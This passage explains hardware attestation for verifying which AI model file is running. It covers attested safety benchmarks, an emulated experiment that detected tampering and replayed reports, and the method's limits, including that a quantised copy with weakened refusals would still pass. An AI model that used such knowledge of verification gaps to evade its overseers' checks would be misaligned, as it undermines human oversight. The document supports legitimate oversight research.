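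A successful check is evidence that the approved files loaded in a genuine protected environment. The environment also signs each output, so later changes can be detected. Bicakci builds on work by Schnabl and colleagues, who proposed running safety benchmarks inside such an environment so that outsiders could confirm which model produced the scores. If a hosted service attested to the same hashes, users would know they were getting the tested version.

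Attestation doesn't show that the approved model behaves well. A copy that lost its refusals in quantisation would still pass if its hash was on the approved list. Bicakci also points out that the check depends on trusting the chip maker, and that an agency has a conflict of interest if it maintains its own list.

The hardware also has to measure the model file. Sokolov notes that many systems verify only the software that starts the machine, which doesn't identify the model. Sokolov tried a check that covers the model in a small experiment, using a software-emulated security chip and a placeholder for the model's hash. The check accepted the correct setup and detected a change to that placeholder, a replayed report and a forged output. The experiment demonstrates the procedure but doesn't test real hardware or a real model file.

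Attestation does not guarantee that anyone can reproduce a particular answer. If the model samples at random, a repeat run would need the same random number generator state, sampling settings and numerical routines.
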